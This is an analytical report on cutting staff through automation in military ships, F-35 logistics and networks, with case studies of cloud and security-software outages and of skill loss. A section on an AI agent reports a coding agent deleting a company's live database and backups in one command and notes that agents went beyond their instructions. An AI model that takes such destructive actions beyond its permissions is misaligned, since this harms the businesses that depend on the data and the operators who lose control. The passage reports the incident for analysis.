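In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain suffered separate collisions that killed 17 sailors. Fitzgerald had sailed for some time without quartermasters, the sailors who specialise in navigation. Some of the sailors steering McCain came from other ships and had no training on its steering system, according to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021). The Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training contributed to the accidents, as GAO noted in its 2021 review.

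These accidents happened about five years after optimal manning ended. Fitzgerald was short of specialists, and McCain's crew lacked training on the equipment. Automation had not replaced the missing people. But a smaller crew has fewer sailors who can cover for an absent specialist, even when software reduces the daily workload.

The record of the cruisers and destroyers is stronger evidence against the Navy's method of calculating crews than against automation. The Navy cut crews partly by assuming that sailors would work longer and lose less time. Even if the automation had worked perfectly, the ships would still have had too few people for the work in port that the method left out.

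### Ships designed for small crews

The Littoral Combat Ship and the Zumwalt-class destroyer are a fairer test, because the Navy designed both for small crews from the start. In 2003 GAO advised the Navy to require ship programmes to set crew-size goals by studying what people and machines would each do. The Pentagon agreed, but the crews of both classes still grew.

The Navy planned the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, with a core crew of 40. Separate groups would come aboard to operate its aircraft and whichever set of mission equipment it carried. Automated controls would run much of the machinery, and contractors and shore staff would do most of the maintenance in port. By 2013, when the first ship made a long deployment to Singapore, the core crew had risen to 50. In 2016 the Navy decided to merge the core and mission crews into a single crew of 70 and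 rotate two such crews on most ships.

Counting only the people aboard understates how many people the class needs. A ship with two crews of 70 employs 140 sailors, plus the aviation group, contractors and shore staff. The second crew does let the ship spend more of the year at sea.

A breakdown in Singapore in January 2016 illustrates the risk of a small crew that depends on outside maintenance. Sailors on USS Fort Worth badly damaged the gears that connect its engines to the propulsion system when they started the engines without enough oil reaching the gears. The crew had not followed the correct procedure, which could happen on a ship of any size. Faulty design caused some other engine trouble in the ship's class, so crew size cannot explain all the breakdowns in the class.

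The Zumwalt class grew from a design that the Navy had hoped would need only about 95 sailors. The first ship entered service in 2016 with a crew of 147, plus 28 people for its aircraft. It relied on a single computing system to run much of the ship, and on automatic firefighting and remote monitoring of machinery.

That is an overrun of at least half, but the result is still impressive. The average older destroyer had 240 enlisted sailors in 2009, not counting officers, and Zumwalt is a much larger ship. Automation and redesign together seem to have removed many posts. The Navy built only three ships of the class and changed their main mission after cancelling the ammunition for their guns, so their costs and readiness are a poor guide to the effects of small crews.

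GAO concluded in 2017 that crews on new ship classes had grown as the Navy gained experience operating them, and might grow further. A planner who uses the first crew estimate for a new ship will probably budget for too few sailors. Even after it grows, the crew may still be much smaller than that of the ship being replaced.

### The F-35's logistics system

The F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) was supposed to diagnose the aircraft, plan maintenance and order support with little human effort. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) notes that the programme's requirements included a smaller "logistics footprint", meaning fewer people and less equipment travelling with the aircraft.

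During a flight, the aircraft records data about its condition on a portable memory device that pilots call the "brick". Afterwards, maintainers load the data onto the squadron's server, where software tracks faults and the remaining life of parts. That server passes data to a national server and then to a central computer owned by Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. More than 65 applications handle maintenance, supplies, training and mission planning.

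Automatic diagnosis produced many false alarms. According to a report quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter*, new aircraft software and hardware tended to set off new false alarms, and the filters meant to remove them lagged behind the updates. Each improvement to the aircraft could therefore make diagnosis worse for a time.

Parts records were also unreliable. ALIS would clear an aircraft to fly only if every part that required an electronic record had a complete one. At one site in June 2018, 213 of 263 spare parts (81 per cent) arrived without these records, according to a Pentagon inspector general's audit cited by GAO. When a record was missing or wrong, ALIS could ground an aircraft that its maintainers knew was safe.

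Commanders often flew such aircraft anyway. People at one base told GAO that leaders commonly accepted more than 20 bad or missing records on a single aircraft. The people at the base also worried that ignoring so many false warnings could lead a squadron to ignore a real one.

Maintainers kept their own spreadsheets because they did not trust the system. One base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. GAO's April 2019 report on F-35 supplies gives a larger and better-known estimate, from an Air Force unit that put its extra tasks and manual workarounds at the equivalent of more than 45,000 hours a year. Maurer (2019), a GAO director, repeated that figure to Congress in *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment*. If one person works 1,700 hours a year, 45,000 hours is the work of about 26 people, and the base's estimate is the work of three to six.

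These are the units' own estimates, and nobody audited the hours. Pentagon testers independently reached the same general conclusion. They found that most functions worked as intended only with a lot of manual effort by administrators and maintainers, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force Moving F-35's ALIS From a Big Broken Box* (2019).

ALIS also took more people to run than the forces had planned. A 2013 study for the Pentagon found that the support plan already used 30 per cent more administrators than a system of that size would normally need. At one Air Force base, about eight contractors supported each squadron server, and the Air Force had decided this was too few. A squadron has at least one server and at most about 24 aircraft, so the base had at least one contractor for every three aircraft.

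An Air Force base, possibly the same one, had 20 service members working full time as "ALIS expeditors", who tracked problems and pressed the contractor to solve them. These were not official posts, so a count of posts would not have included them. The Marine Corps had planned to run ALIS with only military staff but found them too difficult to train and keep, and hired more contractors.

The F-35 is better evidence than the Navy's ships because the extra work came directly from the automation. The maintainers named the faulty function and the task they did by hand because of it. However, GAO visited only five of the ten American bases. People at all five said ALIS had become faster over the previous five years, and at four they could now produce reports they previously could not.

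### How much did ALIS affect readiness?

Squadrons regularly flew F-35s that ALIS indicated should be grounded, so Maurer overstated the aircraft's dependence on the system when telling Congress, "If ALIS doesn't work, the F-35 doesn't work" (reported in Aviation Today's *F-35 JPO ALIS Fix Targeted September 2020*, 2019). The few measurements available also suggest that ALIS failures had a smaller effect than this statement implies.

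One base reported that problems with ALIS had grounded its aircraft for 2 per cent of the possible hours in the year to September 2019. Another reported 0.5 per cent for the previous year. A single location also reported a figure of 9 per cent for aircraft waiting for the contractor to resolve requests for help, mostly about missing and inaccurate records. By comparison, shortages of spare parts grounded aircraft across the fleet about 30 per cent of the time between May and November 2018.

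The figures for ALIS are probably too low. They leave out the hours that maintainers spent on workarounds, and the F-35 programme generally classed groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems. An aircraft grounded by a missing record, for example, can look like one that lacks a part. But even if the true figure were several times the reported 2 per cent, broken and missing parts would still be the larger problem.

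The Pentagon could not settle the question because it had never defined how well ALIS should perform. GAO recommended measures and targets in 2014, but more than five years later the programme still had none. Testers mostly checked whether each version was better than the last, so a version could pass and still create extra work.

F-35 readiness has since fallen further. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an aircraft could fly and perform at least one of its missions dropped from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. The programme blamed parts shortages, slow repairs, corrosion and years of spending too little on support. Air Force officials attributed the latest fall partly to new aircraft that arrived unable to perform missions because their software was late.

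The same review reports that in 2024 the programme office found maintainers waiting until parts ran out before ordering more, rather than using available data to predict when to order. One of the main reasons for building an autonomic logistics system was to order support before anyone ran short. More than twenty years after work on ALIS began, the programme was still trying to introduce predictive ordering.

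### Technical data and the replacement

Lockheed Martin led the development of ALIS, and the Pentagon gave it only broad requirements. To redesign the system, the Pentagon had to establish which parts of the intellectual property it had paid for. Ellen Lord, then its head of acquisition, called this a key part of the redesign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Further F-35 ALIS Fixes in Progress as Pentagon Tackles Jet Costs*.

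The dispute also covers repairs to the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a GAO review, reports that contractors own much of the technical data, so the Pentagon cannot train its own maintainers in some important tasks. At the time, depots could repair only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components. In 2025 GAO found that maintainers could not repair some serious corrosion without contractors, again because they lacked the data.

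Without the data, squadrons rely on Lockheed Martin for work that automation was supposed to save. A squadron with an unfamiliar fault has to send the company a request, and the Pentagon pays a fee for each one. As of GAO's 2020 review, squadrons could not search one another's requests to see whether the company had already solved the problem.

In November 2019 the programme office still hoped to fix ALIS by September 2020. Early in 2020 the Pentagon decided to replace it with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN, and planned to finish by the end of 2022. Also in 2020, GAO warned Congress about technical and managerial uncertainties in the redesign. The programme office, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin had each been working on its own redesign, and the Pentagon had no overall strategy for choosing among them.

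The move from ALIS to ODIN was still under way in 2026. *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) described a $47.6 million order for logistics and mission-planning equipment that covered the move. It lists faster processing, smaller hardware and less work for F-35 personnel among ODIN's benefits, but cites no independent measurements. The smaller hardware alone should help, because squadrons had to transport the old servers in cases weighing about 200 pounds each.

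The order went to Lockheed Martin, which is still doing much of the work on ODIN. One aim of the programme office's earlier redesign had been to let the Pentagon change the system without depending on a single contractor. The order does not settle who will control ODIN's data, and GAO found that the F-35 programme's 2025 recovery plan does not address access to technical data. The plan does include a standard staffing requirement for the whole fleet, which would give the Pentagon a firmer baseline for checking any later claim that ODIN has reduced the number of posts needed.

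### Systems designed for nobody to be there

Satellite ground stations have a better record. The Naval Research Laboratory runs one at Blossom Point in Maryland that operates unattended for part of the day. Engineers can calculate in advance when a satellite will come within range. During each pass, the software points an antenna, collects data, sends prepared commands and compares the satellite's readings with set limits. If a reading falls outside those limits, the software can alert someone at home.

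Filling a position for eight hours a day takes about 1.7 people, compared with 5.2 around the clock. Staff can be cut because nobody has to be in the room at night, but a cruiser may still need sailors to fight fires after their routine work has disappeared.

The laboratory also works in much more favourable conditions than an F-35 squadron. It wrote its own control software, so its engineers can change it without negotiating with a supplier for the data. Satellites cannot rely on repair crews, and their designers usually give them a safe mode, in which a faulty satellite shuts down non-essential systems and waits for instructions. Staff can often take a few hours to respond, which would be too long for an aircraft due to take off in an hour.

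DARPA has tried to extend this approach to ships. Its No Manning Required Ship programme produced Defiant, a crewless vessel about 180 feet long. Because nobody would live aboard, the designers could leave out bunks, a galley and crew passageways. DARPA set a goal of up to a year at sea without human maintenance. The design includes spare capacity so that the ship can continue at reduced performance after some equipment fails, and workers can make repairs in port.

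Removing a ship's entire crew allows savings that removing only part of it does not. A destroyer that loses a fifth of its crew still needs kitchens, toilets, fresh water and lifeboats, and enough people to save the ship if it is hit. Defiant has no crew, so it needs no living space, and its owners can more easily accept losing it because no one would die.

DARPA christened Defiant in August 2025 and planned a long trial at sea. The ship was designed to operate for a year without maintenance, and only a voyage about that long would test whether it could. DARPA would also need to count the people ashore who monitor the ship, plan its missions and repair it afterwards. If each ship needed a large team in port, most of the sailors' work would have been moved ashore rather than eliminated.

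Blossom Point and Defiant both have a narrow range of tasks and fairly uniform equipment, and their designers assumed from the start that nobody would be present. ALIS had to support three American services and many foreign buyers, with three versions of the aircraft and several configurations of each. The Littoral Combat Ship was supposed to change missions by changing equipment, so its small crew had to work with different specialists and machines each time. The Navy removed people from the older cruisers and destroyers, whose designers had assumed a large crew.

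A force could apply this to some existing networks without building anything as unusual as Defiant. A remote site is a good candidate for being left unattended at night if it has one standard set of equipment, a spare for each important part and users who can tolerate a short outage. A headquarters with five generations of equipment is a poor candidate, even if the same software could do most of the routine work at both sites.

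## What happens when the automation itself fails?

Standard equipment makes a site easier to leave unattended, but it exposes every site to the same faults. A *common failure* is a single fault that disables many systems at once because they share software, data or control. An administrator who types a wrong command on one server usually damages only that server, and may notice the error before repeating it on the next. A self-managing system can apply the same mistake to every server under its control within seconds.

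Automation also adds failures that are rare in manually run networks. Two automatic processes can undo each other's work. Repair tools may depend on the network that has gone down. Automatic recovery can also hide small faults until several combine.

Companies have published the most useful accounts of such failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has committed to publishing a report after every major outage and keeping it available for at least five years. Armed forces seldom publish anything comparable. When a classified network at the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, went down in November 2026, the NSA mentioned "scheduled routine maintenance" in a three-sentence statement but did not say whether people or software had been doing the work. Yorktown's loss of propulsion, caused by a single zero, is one of the few military cases with a public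 explanation.

### Amazon: two updates in conflict

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to the software that maintains the database's address records, which other programs use to find it. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of these records, far too many for people to update by hand.

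One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and apply the latest list. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address, the Planner had produced many newer lists. A second Enactor had already applied the newest and was starting to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted as out of date, leaving the address record empty.

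Each step was reasonable on its own. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new list, so the automation could not repair the damage. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, but they were copies of the same program and shared its defects. This defect appeared only when two Enactors worked on the same address.

AWS's engineers traced the problem to the address records within 50 minutes and restored them after 2 hours 37 minutes. Before they could restore the records, they had to repair some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery.

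Most of the disruption came afterwards. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and needs the database to renew it. Leases ran out while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. The system had recovered its leases by 5.28 a.m.

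A backlog of network settings then built up. New servers went into service before their settings arrived, so working machines failed automatic health checks. The system repeatedly removed these machines from service and restored them. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered an automatic transfer that took more working capacity out of service. The engineers ended this at 9.36 a.m. by switching off the automatic transfer.

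The main event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and the database itself was unreachable for less than three of them. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect. AWS does not say how many engineers took part in the recovery, so its account does not help estimate how small a staff could have managed it.

### Facebook: repair tools on the broken network

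On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance of the network that links Facebook's data centres, a command meant to assess available capacity disconnected all of them, and engineers had trouble reaching the fault. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company does not say whether a person or a program issued the command.

The automation then made matters worse. Facebook's address servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, stop advertising themselves when they lose contact with the data centres. This rule is sensible when one location loses its link, because it keeps users away from that location. But this time every location lost contact, so every address server withdrew, even though they were all still running. According to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, it looked from outside as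 if someone had pulled the cables from all the data centres at once.

Many of the engineers' usual tools needed the same address records, and the separate network for emergency access was down as well. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures delayed their entry and made the equipment hard to alter. Once the links were restored, the engineers brought services back gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have caused new failures. Regular drills in shutting down whole regions had prepared them for this stage, though they had never rehearsed losing the entire network between data centres. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes reported that the outage lasted more than seven hours.

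The delay is likely to be longer in a military network with unattended sites. If the nearest qualified person is five hours away, the repair starts five hours late. One person can also visit only one site at a time.

### CrowdStrike: a repair at every desk

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 required people to attend to a very large number of computers in person. The company sells security software that runs on its customers' machines and looks for attacks, a form of self-protection. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The update made computers crash, restart and crash again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes the outage to a bug in content validation, so, as at Facebook, the check that should have stopped a bad change was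 defective. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many computers that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key.

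CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online nearly six days after the update. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives about 99 per cent after nearly eleven days, which is within the normal weekly variation. Both percentages include sensors that never crashed. If the update had crashed half of all sensors, a total of 3 per cent still offline would be 6 per cent of those that crashed.

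The time this kind of recovery takes depends directly on the number of administrators. If a base has 5,000 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes of someone's time, the work totals 1,250 hours. Twenty administrators working 12-hour days would finish in a little over five days, while five would need three weeks. Other staff could help if someone had printed the instructions and could hand out the recovery keys safely.

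### Faults that combine

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 had several small causes. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the company's preliminary report. A defect had been present unnoticed since July in the servers that carry traffic into Microsoft's network. In November, a routine transfer of Teams traffic raised the load when an unrelated problem had already disabled about 14 per cent of server capacity. As servers stopped responding, software redirected their traffic to others, which then failed too, until more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. Full recovery took over 24 hours. Microsoft said that neither hostile activity nor AI agents played any part in the outage.

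Self-healing systems redirect traffic around a failed server, which works well when the fault is confined to that server. When the load caused the failure, redirecting it spreads the failure to other servers. Administrators moving traffic by hand might stop after losing the first few servers, but they would be much slower in the many cases where redirecting is right.

Old and new equipment can also work badly together, which matters for armed forces because they use both. On 13 November the US aviation regulator halted departures nationwide after its older telecommunications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites involved. Staff helped to stabilise the network by blocking both sites. The regulator had not yet established the root cause.

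The NSA's outage came a few days later, during repair work. A defence official told the Associated Press that it disrupted NSANet, the agency's classified internal network (*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). According to a second-hand account by Attack of the Fanboy, *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a language for building websites, and that some systems had not come back up as expected. The same account cites a CNN report that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees that night. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

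The pressure to patch so quickly comes partly from automation elsewhere, because AI models now find flaws much faster and attackers can use them too. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. That article's headline claim rests on three unnamed people, but Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Forlini adds that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that one AI model had exposed. Automatic fault-finding has so far created work for people at that bank, at least.

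### An AI agent deletes a database

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

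Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he writes that some of his customers cannot operate their businesses without the software.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, which carried an access token. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway admitted a deletion sent this way had taken effect at once "with no way to undo it", even though the company had a delayed-deletion feature. Railway recovered the data within days and extended its 48-hour delay to cover such commands.

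A careless employee with the same token could have sent the same command, so the case is evidence about permissions and backups as much as about AI. But a script would have sent the command only if someone had written it in, while agents in the tests described earlier often went beyond what their instructions allowed. Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession, but this is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong.

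Other cases are harder to classify. After several outages of Amazon's website and app in early 2026, the company said that only one incident had involved AI and that user error had caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that this reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. Such disputes make it difficult for outsiders to count the outages that agents cause.

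An agent that keeps trying could be worse than one that makes a single mistake. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will resolve many incidents, then meet one too complex for them and make it worse before anyone gets involved. Administrators would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. Amazon's engineers had a milder version of this problem in 2025 with much simpler software, when they had to switch off the automatic transfer to get their capacity back.

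### Many small faults or one large one

Suppose a network has 50 faults a year and administrators take an hour to repair each one. Automation repairs 45 of them in two minutes each, for a total of 1.5 hours, and administrators spend 5 hours on the rest. But once every two years the automation fails and takes the whole network down. If recovery takes 24 hours, this adds an average of 12 hours a year. If it takes 96 hours, because few people can still rebuild the system, it adds an average of 48.

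| Arrangement | Hours of service lost per year |
|---|---|
| Administrators repair everything | 50 |
| Automation, no general failure | 6.5 |
| Automation, general failure with 24-hour recovery | 18.5 |
| Automation, general failure with 96-hour recovery | 54.5 |

The automation reduces total downtime if recovery takes less than 87 hours. Facebook, Amazon, PocketOS and Microsoft all recovered well within that limit, while the last of CrowdStrike's customers did not. Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft have far more engineers than a military base does, and PocketOS depended on its supplier to recover the data.

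The comparison is biased against the automated network in one respect, because it leaves out the general failures that hand-run networks have too. If the hand-run network also had one every two years and recovered in 24 hours, it would lose 62 hours a year, more than the automated network loses even with a 96-hour recovery.

A short trial would probably miss the problem. If general failures happen at random and average one every two years, a one-year trial has about a 61 per cent chance of including none. That trial would show 6.5 hours lost instead of 50, and the force might then cut the people who could have kept recovery to 24 hours.

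### When an enemy causes the failure

An enemy can time a failure for the day when it does the most harm, a risk that annual averages don't reflect. They may not even need to break any equipment, because a self-managing system acts on its readings, and false sensor data can make its repairs harm the network. Amazon's health checks removed working machines because of accidentally misleading readings, and an enemy might cause the same effect deliberately by making working equipment look faulty. Engineers can require two independent readings before a drastic repair, but someone then has to investigate when the readings disagree.

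Poisoned training data works more slowly. If an intruder is already active while a system is learning what normal traffic looks like, it may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. Engineers would have no faulty code to correct. They would have to retrain the system, which requires knowing which records are clean.

Capturing the update channel would give an enemy the widest reach. CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty file to 8.5 million computers in little more than an hour, and they accepted it because it came from a trusted supplier. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, had installed those updates. Turning off automatic updates is a poor remedy, though, because it leaves known flaws open for longer.

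Recovery from an attack also needs more skilled work than recovery from an accident. Restoring a system from its latest backup may restore the intruder's access as well, so administrators must first find out when the break-in happened.

### What the defences cost in staff

In a *staged release*, engineers install a change on a few machines, watch them, and extend it to the rest only if those machines stay healthy. A staged release would have confined the CrowdStrike crash to a small group of machines, because the fault appeared immediately. It would probably not have caught Microsoft's defect, which took about four months to appear. Staff have to maintain a test group that resembles the rest of the network, judge the results and support two versions in the meantime. The number of patches makes this difficult. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff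 did not always have time to test every update fully, and that attackers could exploit the known flaws.

AWS is adding a rate limit on how much capacity a single part of its network can remove when health checks fail. The limit takes little work once engineers have set it, but it can also delay a large repair that is correct, so someone must be available to lift it.

*Diverse software* protects against a defect in any one product. If half of a force's sites use one security product and half use another, a bad update to one leaves half the sites working. However, the force needs people who know each product. If one product takes three maintainers, two could take nearly six, and administrators cannot move between sites as easily. Diversity also conflicts with consolidation such as DISA's DODNet, which saves posts largely by making equipment uniform. A force could compromise by using different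 products only for the few functions that everything else needs, such as logging in and finding network addresses.

*Independent recovery access* is a route to the equipment that does not use the main network's links, address records or passwords. Facebook's emergency route failed together with its main one, so administrators have to test the emergency route with the main network disconnected. They must also guard it, since an attacker could use it too. Facebook considered its strong security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. Remote sites also need a watch of about five repairers who can reach them, though one watch can cover many sites.

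*Manual fallback* means that people can run the essential services while the automation is off. It usually needs the most staff, because it requires up-to-date written procedures, practice, and people who understand the system. A two-day drill for 20 people, held four times a year, takes 1,280 hours, or about three-quarters of one person's annual work. If the drills cut recovery from 96 hours to 24, they would save an average of 36 hours of downtime a year. The drills add little work, and the main cost is employing 20 people who can take part in them. A network centre that has cut its staff from 21 to 8 no longer has that many.

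## Can the people who remain still take over?

Manual fallback works only if the remaining staff can do by hand what the software normally does. They need recent practice and access to the system's internals, though a supplier may control that access. The force also needs a way to turn new staff into experts.

### The work that kept people ready

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason to expect that the remaining staff will have trouble taking over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

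Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to step in when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. But skill fades without use, and the machine has taken over the easy work that kept the operator in practice. After years of watching a screen, an operator may be no more skilled than a beginner.

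Bainbridge distinguished between knowing how a plant works and knowing what it is doing at the moment. People recall the first kind more easily the more often they use it, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. The second kind takes time to build up on each shift, so operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An administrator called in at 3 a.m. to work on a network that has been reconfiguring itself all week may lack both kinds of knowledge.

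The network in the earlier example had 50 faults a year, of which automation repaired 45. If 20 administrators share the repairs equally, each handles 2.5 faults a year before automation and one every four years afterwards. If the force then cuts the staff to eight, each handles one about every 19 months. Cutting posts therefore gives each remaining person more practice than keeping everyone would. Each still gets only a quarter of the practice they had before automation, all of it on faults that the software could not repair.

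Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators but did not measure how fast the ability to diagnose faults fades. Part of her argument concerns physical skills, such as adjusting a control at the right moment, which matter little to administrators who type commands. Her argument about diagnosis applies to them much more directly.

### Where experts come from

Bainbridge also mentioned a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Staff cuts make this worse. Junior staff usually do the routine tasks, so automation makes their posts the easiest to cut, but future experts learn the job in those posts.

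Suppose a force needs four experts and each serves for eight years, so one leaves every two years. Suppose also that one in four junior administrators becomes an expert after five years in a junior post. The force must then recruit two juniors a year, which requires ten junior posts. If it keeps only four of those posts because software does the rest of the work, it will train enough people to maintain only between one and two experts.

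The shortage would take years to appear, because the existing experts would stay on and juniors already in training would still qualify. A trial of a year or two would miss it. The force could hire experts from industry instead, but that works only while companies keep training juniors.

*Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) gives some idea of how administrators learn. It reports on field visits to large American data centres, where the researchers filmed nearly 200 hours of database and web administrators at work. The administrators rehearsed most changes on test machines before making them on a live system, and might spend a week preparing to type a handful of commands.

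One of them, Christine, had to move some database tables, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike had done it, so he sat beside her during the rehearsals and checked each command. In the last rehearsal, a missing semicolon made a script fail. They spent a long time trying to delete a faulty table before they realised that it did not exist, and it took over an hour to return the system to its starting point.

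This is a good argument for automating the task, since tested software would not have lost the semicolon. But the session also gave Christine supervised practice at an unfamiliar job and at recovering from a mistake, which she would not have had if the database had moved its own tables.

Barrett and colleagues also expected self-managing tools to hide too much. Designers of automation tend to leave out details they think operators no longer need. This makes routine work easier, but in an emergency the administrator needs those details quickly. Some administrators in the study already distrusted graphical tools and preferred typed commands, because the displays sometimes lagged behind the state of the system.

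Much of their work also lay outside the faulty system. In three troubleshooting episodes, about a quarter of the time went on obstacles such as finding the person who could grant access to a server. Software that repairs the server does not remove such obstacles, and a smaller staff may include fewer people who know whom to ask.

Barrett and colleagues worked for IBM, which was promoting autonomic computing, so they had little reason to exaggerate its dangers. But they observed people running mostly conventional systems, and their claims about self-managing ones were largely predictions.

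### The Patriot crews

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when a force cuts training because it trusts the automation. Patriot chooses targets as well as managing its own equipment, but its crews, like administrators supervising a self-managing network, must recognise when the system is wrong and step in. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

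*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts the Army's experience with Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, which could not handle ambiguous situations reliably. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war confident in that mode, and then staffed the crews with less experienced people and gave them less training.

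During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the unit fired in self-defence. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired.

The second loss happened under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure.

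The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem-solving. Hawley attributes this to units concentrating on certifying crews for duty, since crews could qualify by following procedures correctly. They had little preparation for situations the procedures did not cover. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

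After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission first. When commanders stop trusting an automated system and the crew cannot safely run it another way, commanders can lose the use of it entirely.

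The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and that routine reassignments still took people out of the job before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Hawley's account is personal, and he had an interest in showing he was right, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. His account also does not let us separate the effect of poor training from the effects of radar interference and a badly designed automatic mode. Many of the crews had never had enough training to acquire the skills, so they could not have lost them through disuse.

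Administrators usually have more time than a Patriot crew and can reverse more of their mistakes, but the Patriot lesson about personnel policy applies more closely to them. A force that reassigns administrators every two or three years will have trouble building expertise on a complicated network, and automation makes the problem easier to overlook because the network runs well most of the time.

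### What experiments show about lost skill

The best-known recent study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days but not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after.

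The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had been in practice for more than 27 years on average and had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

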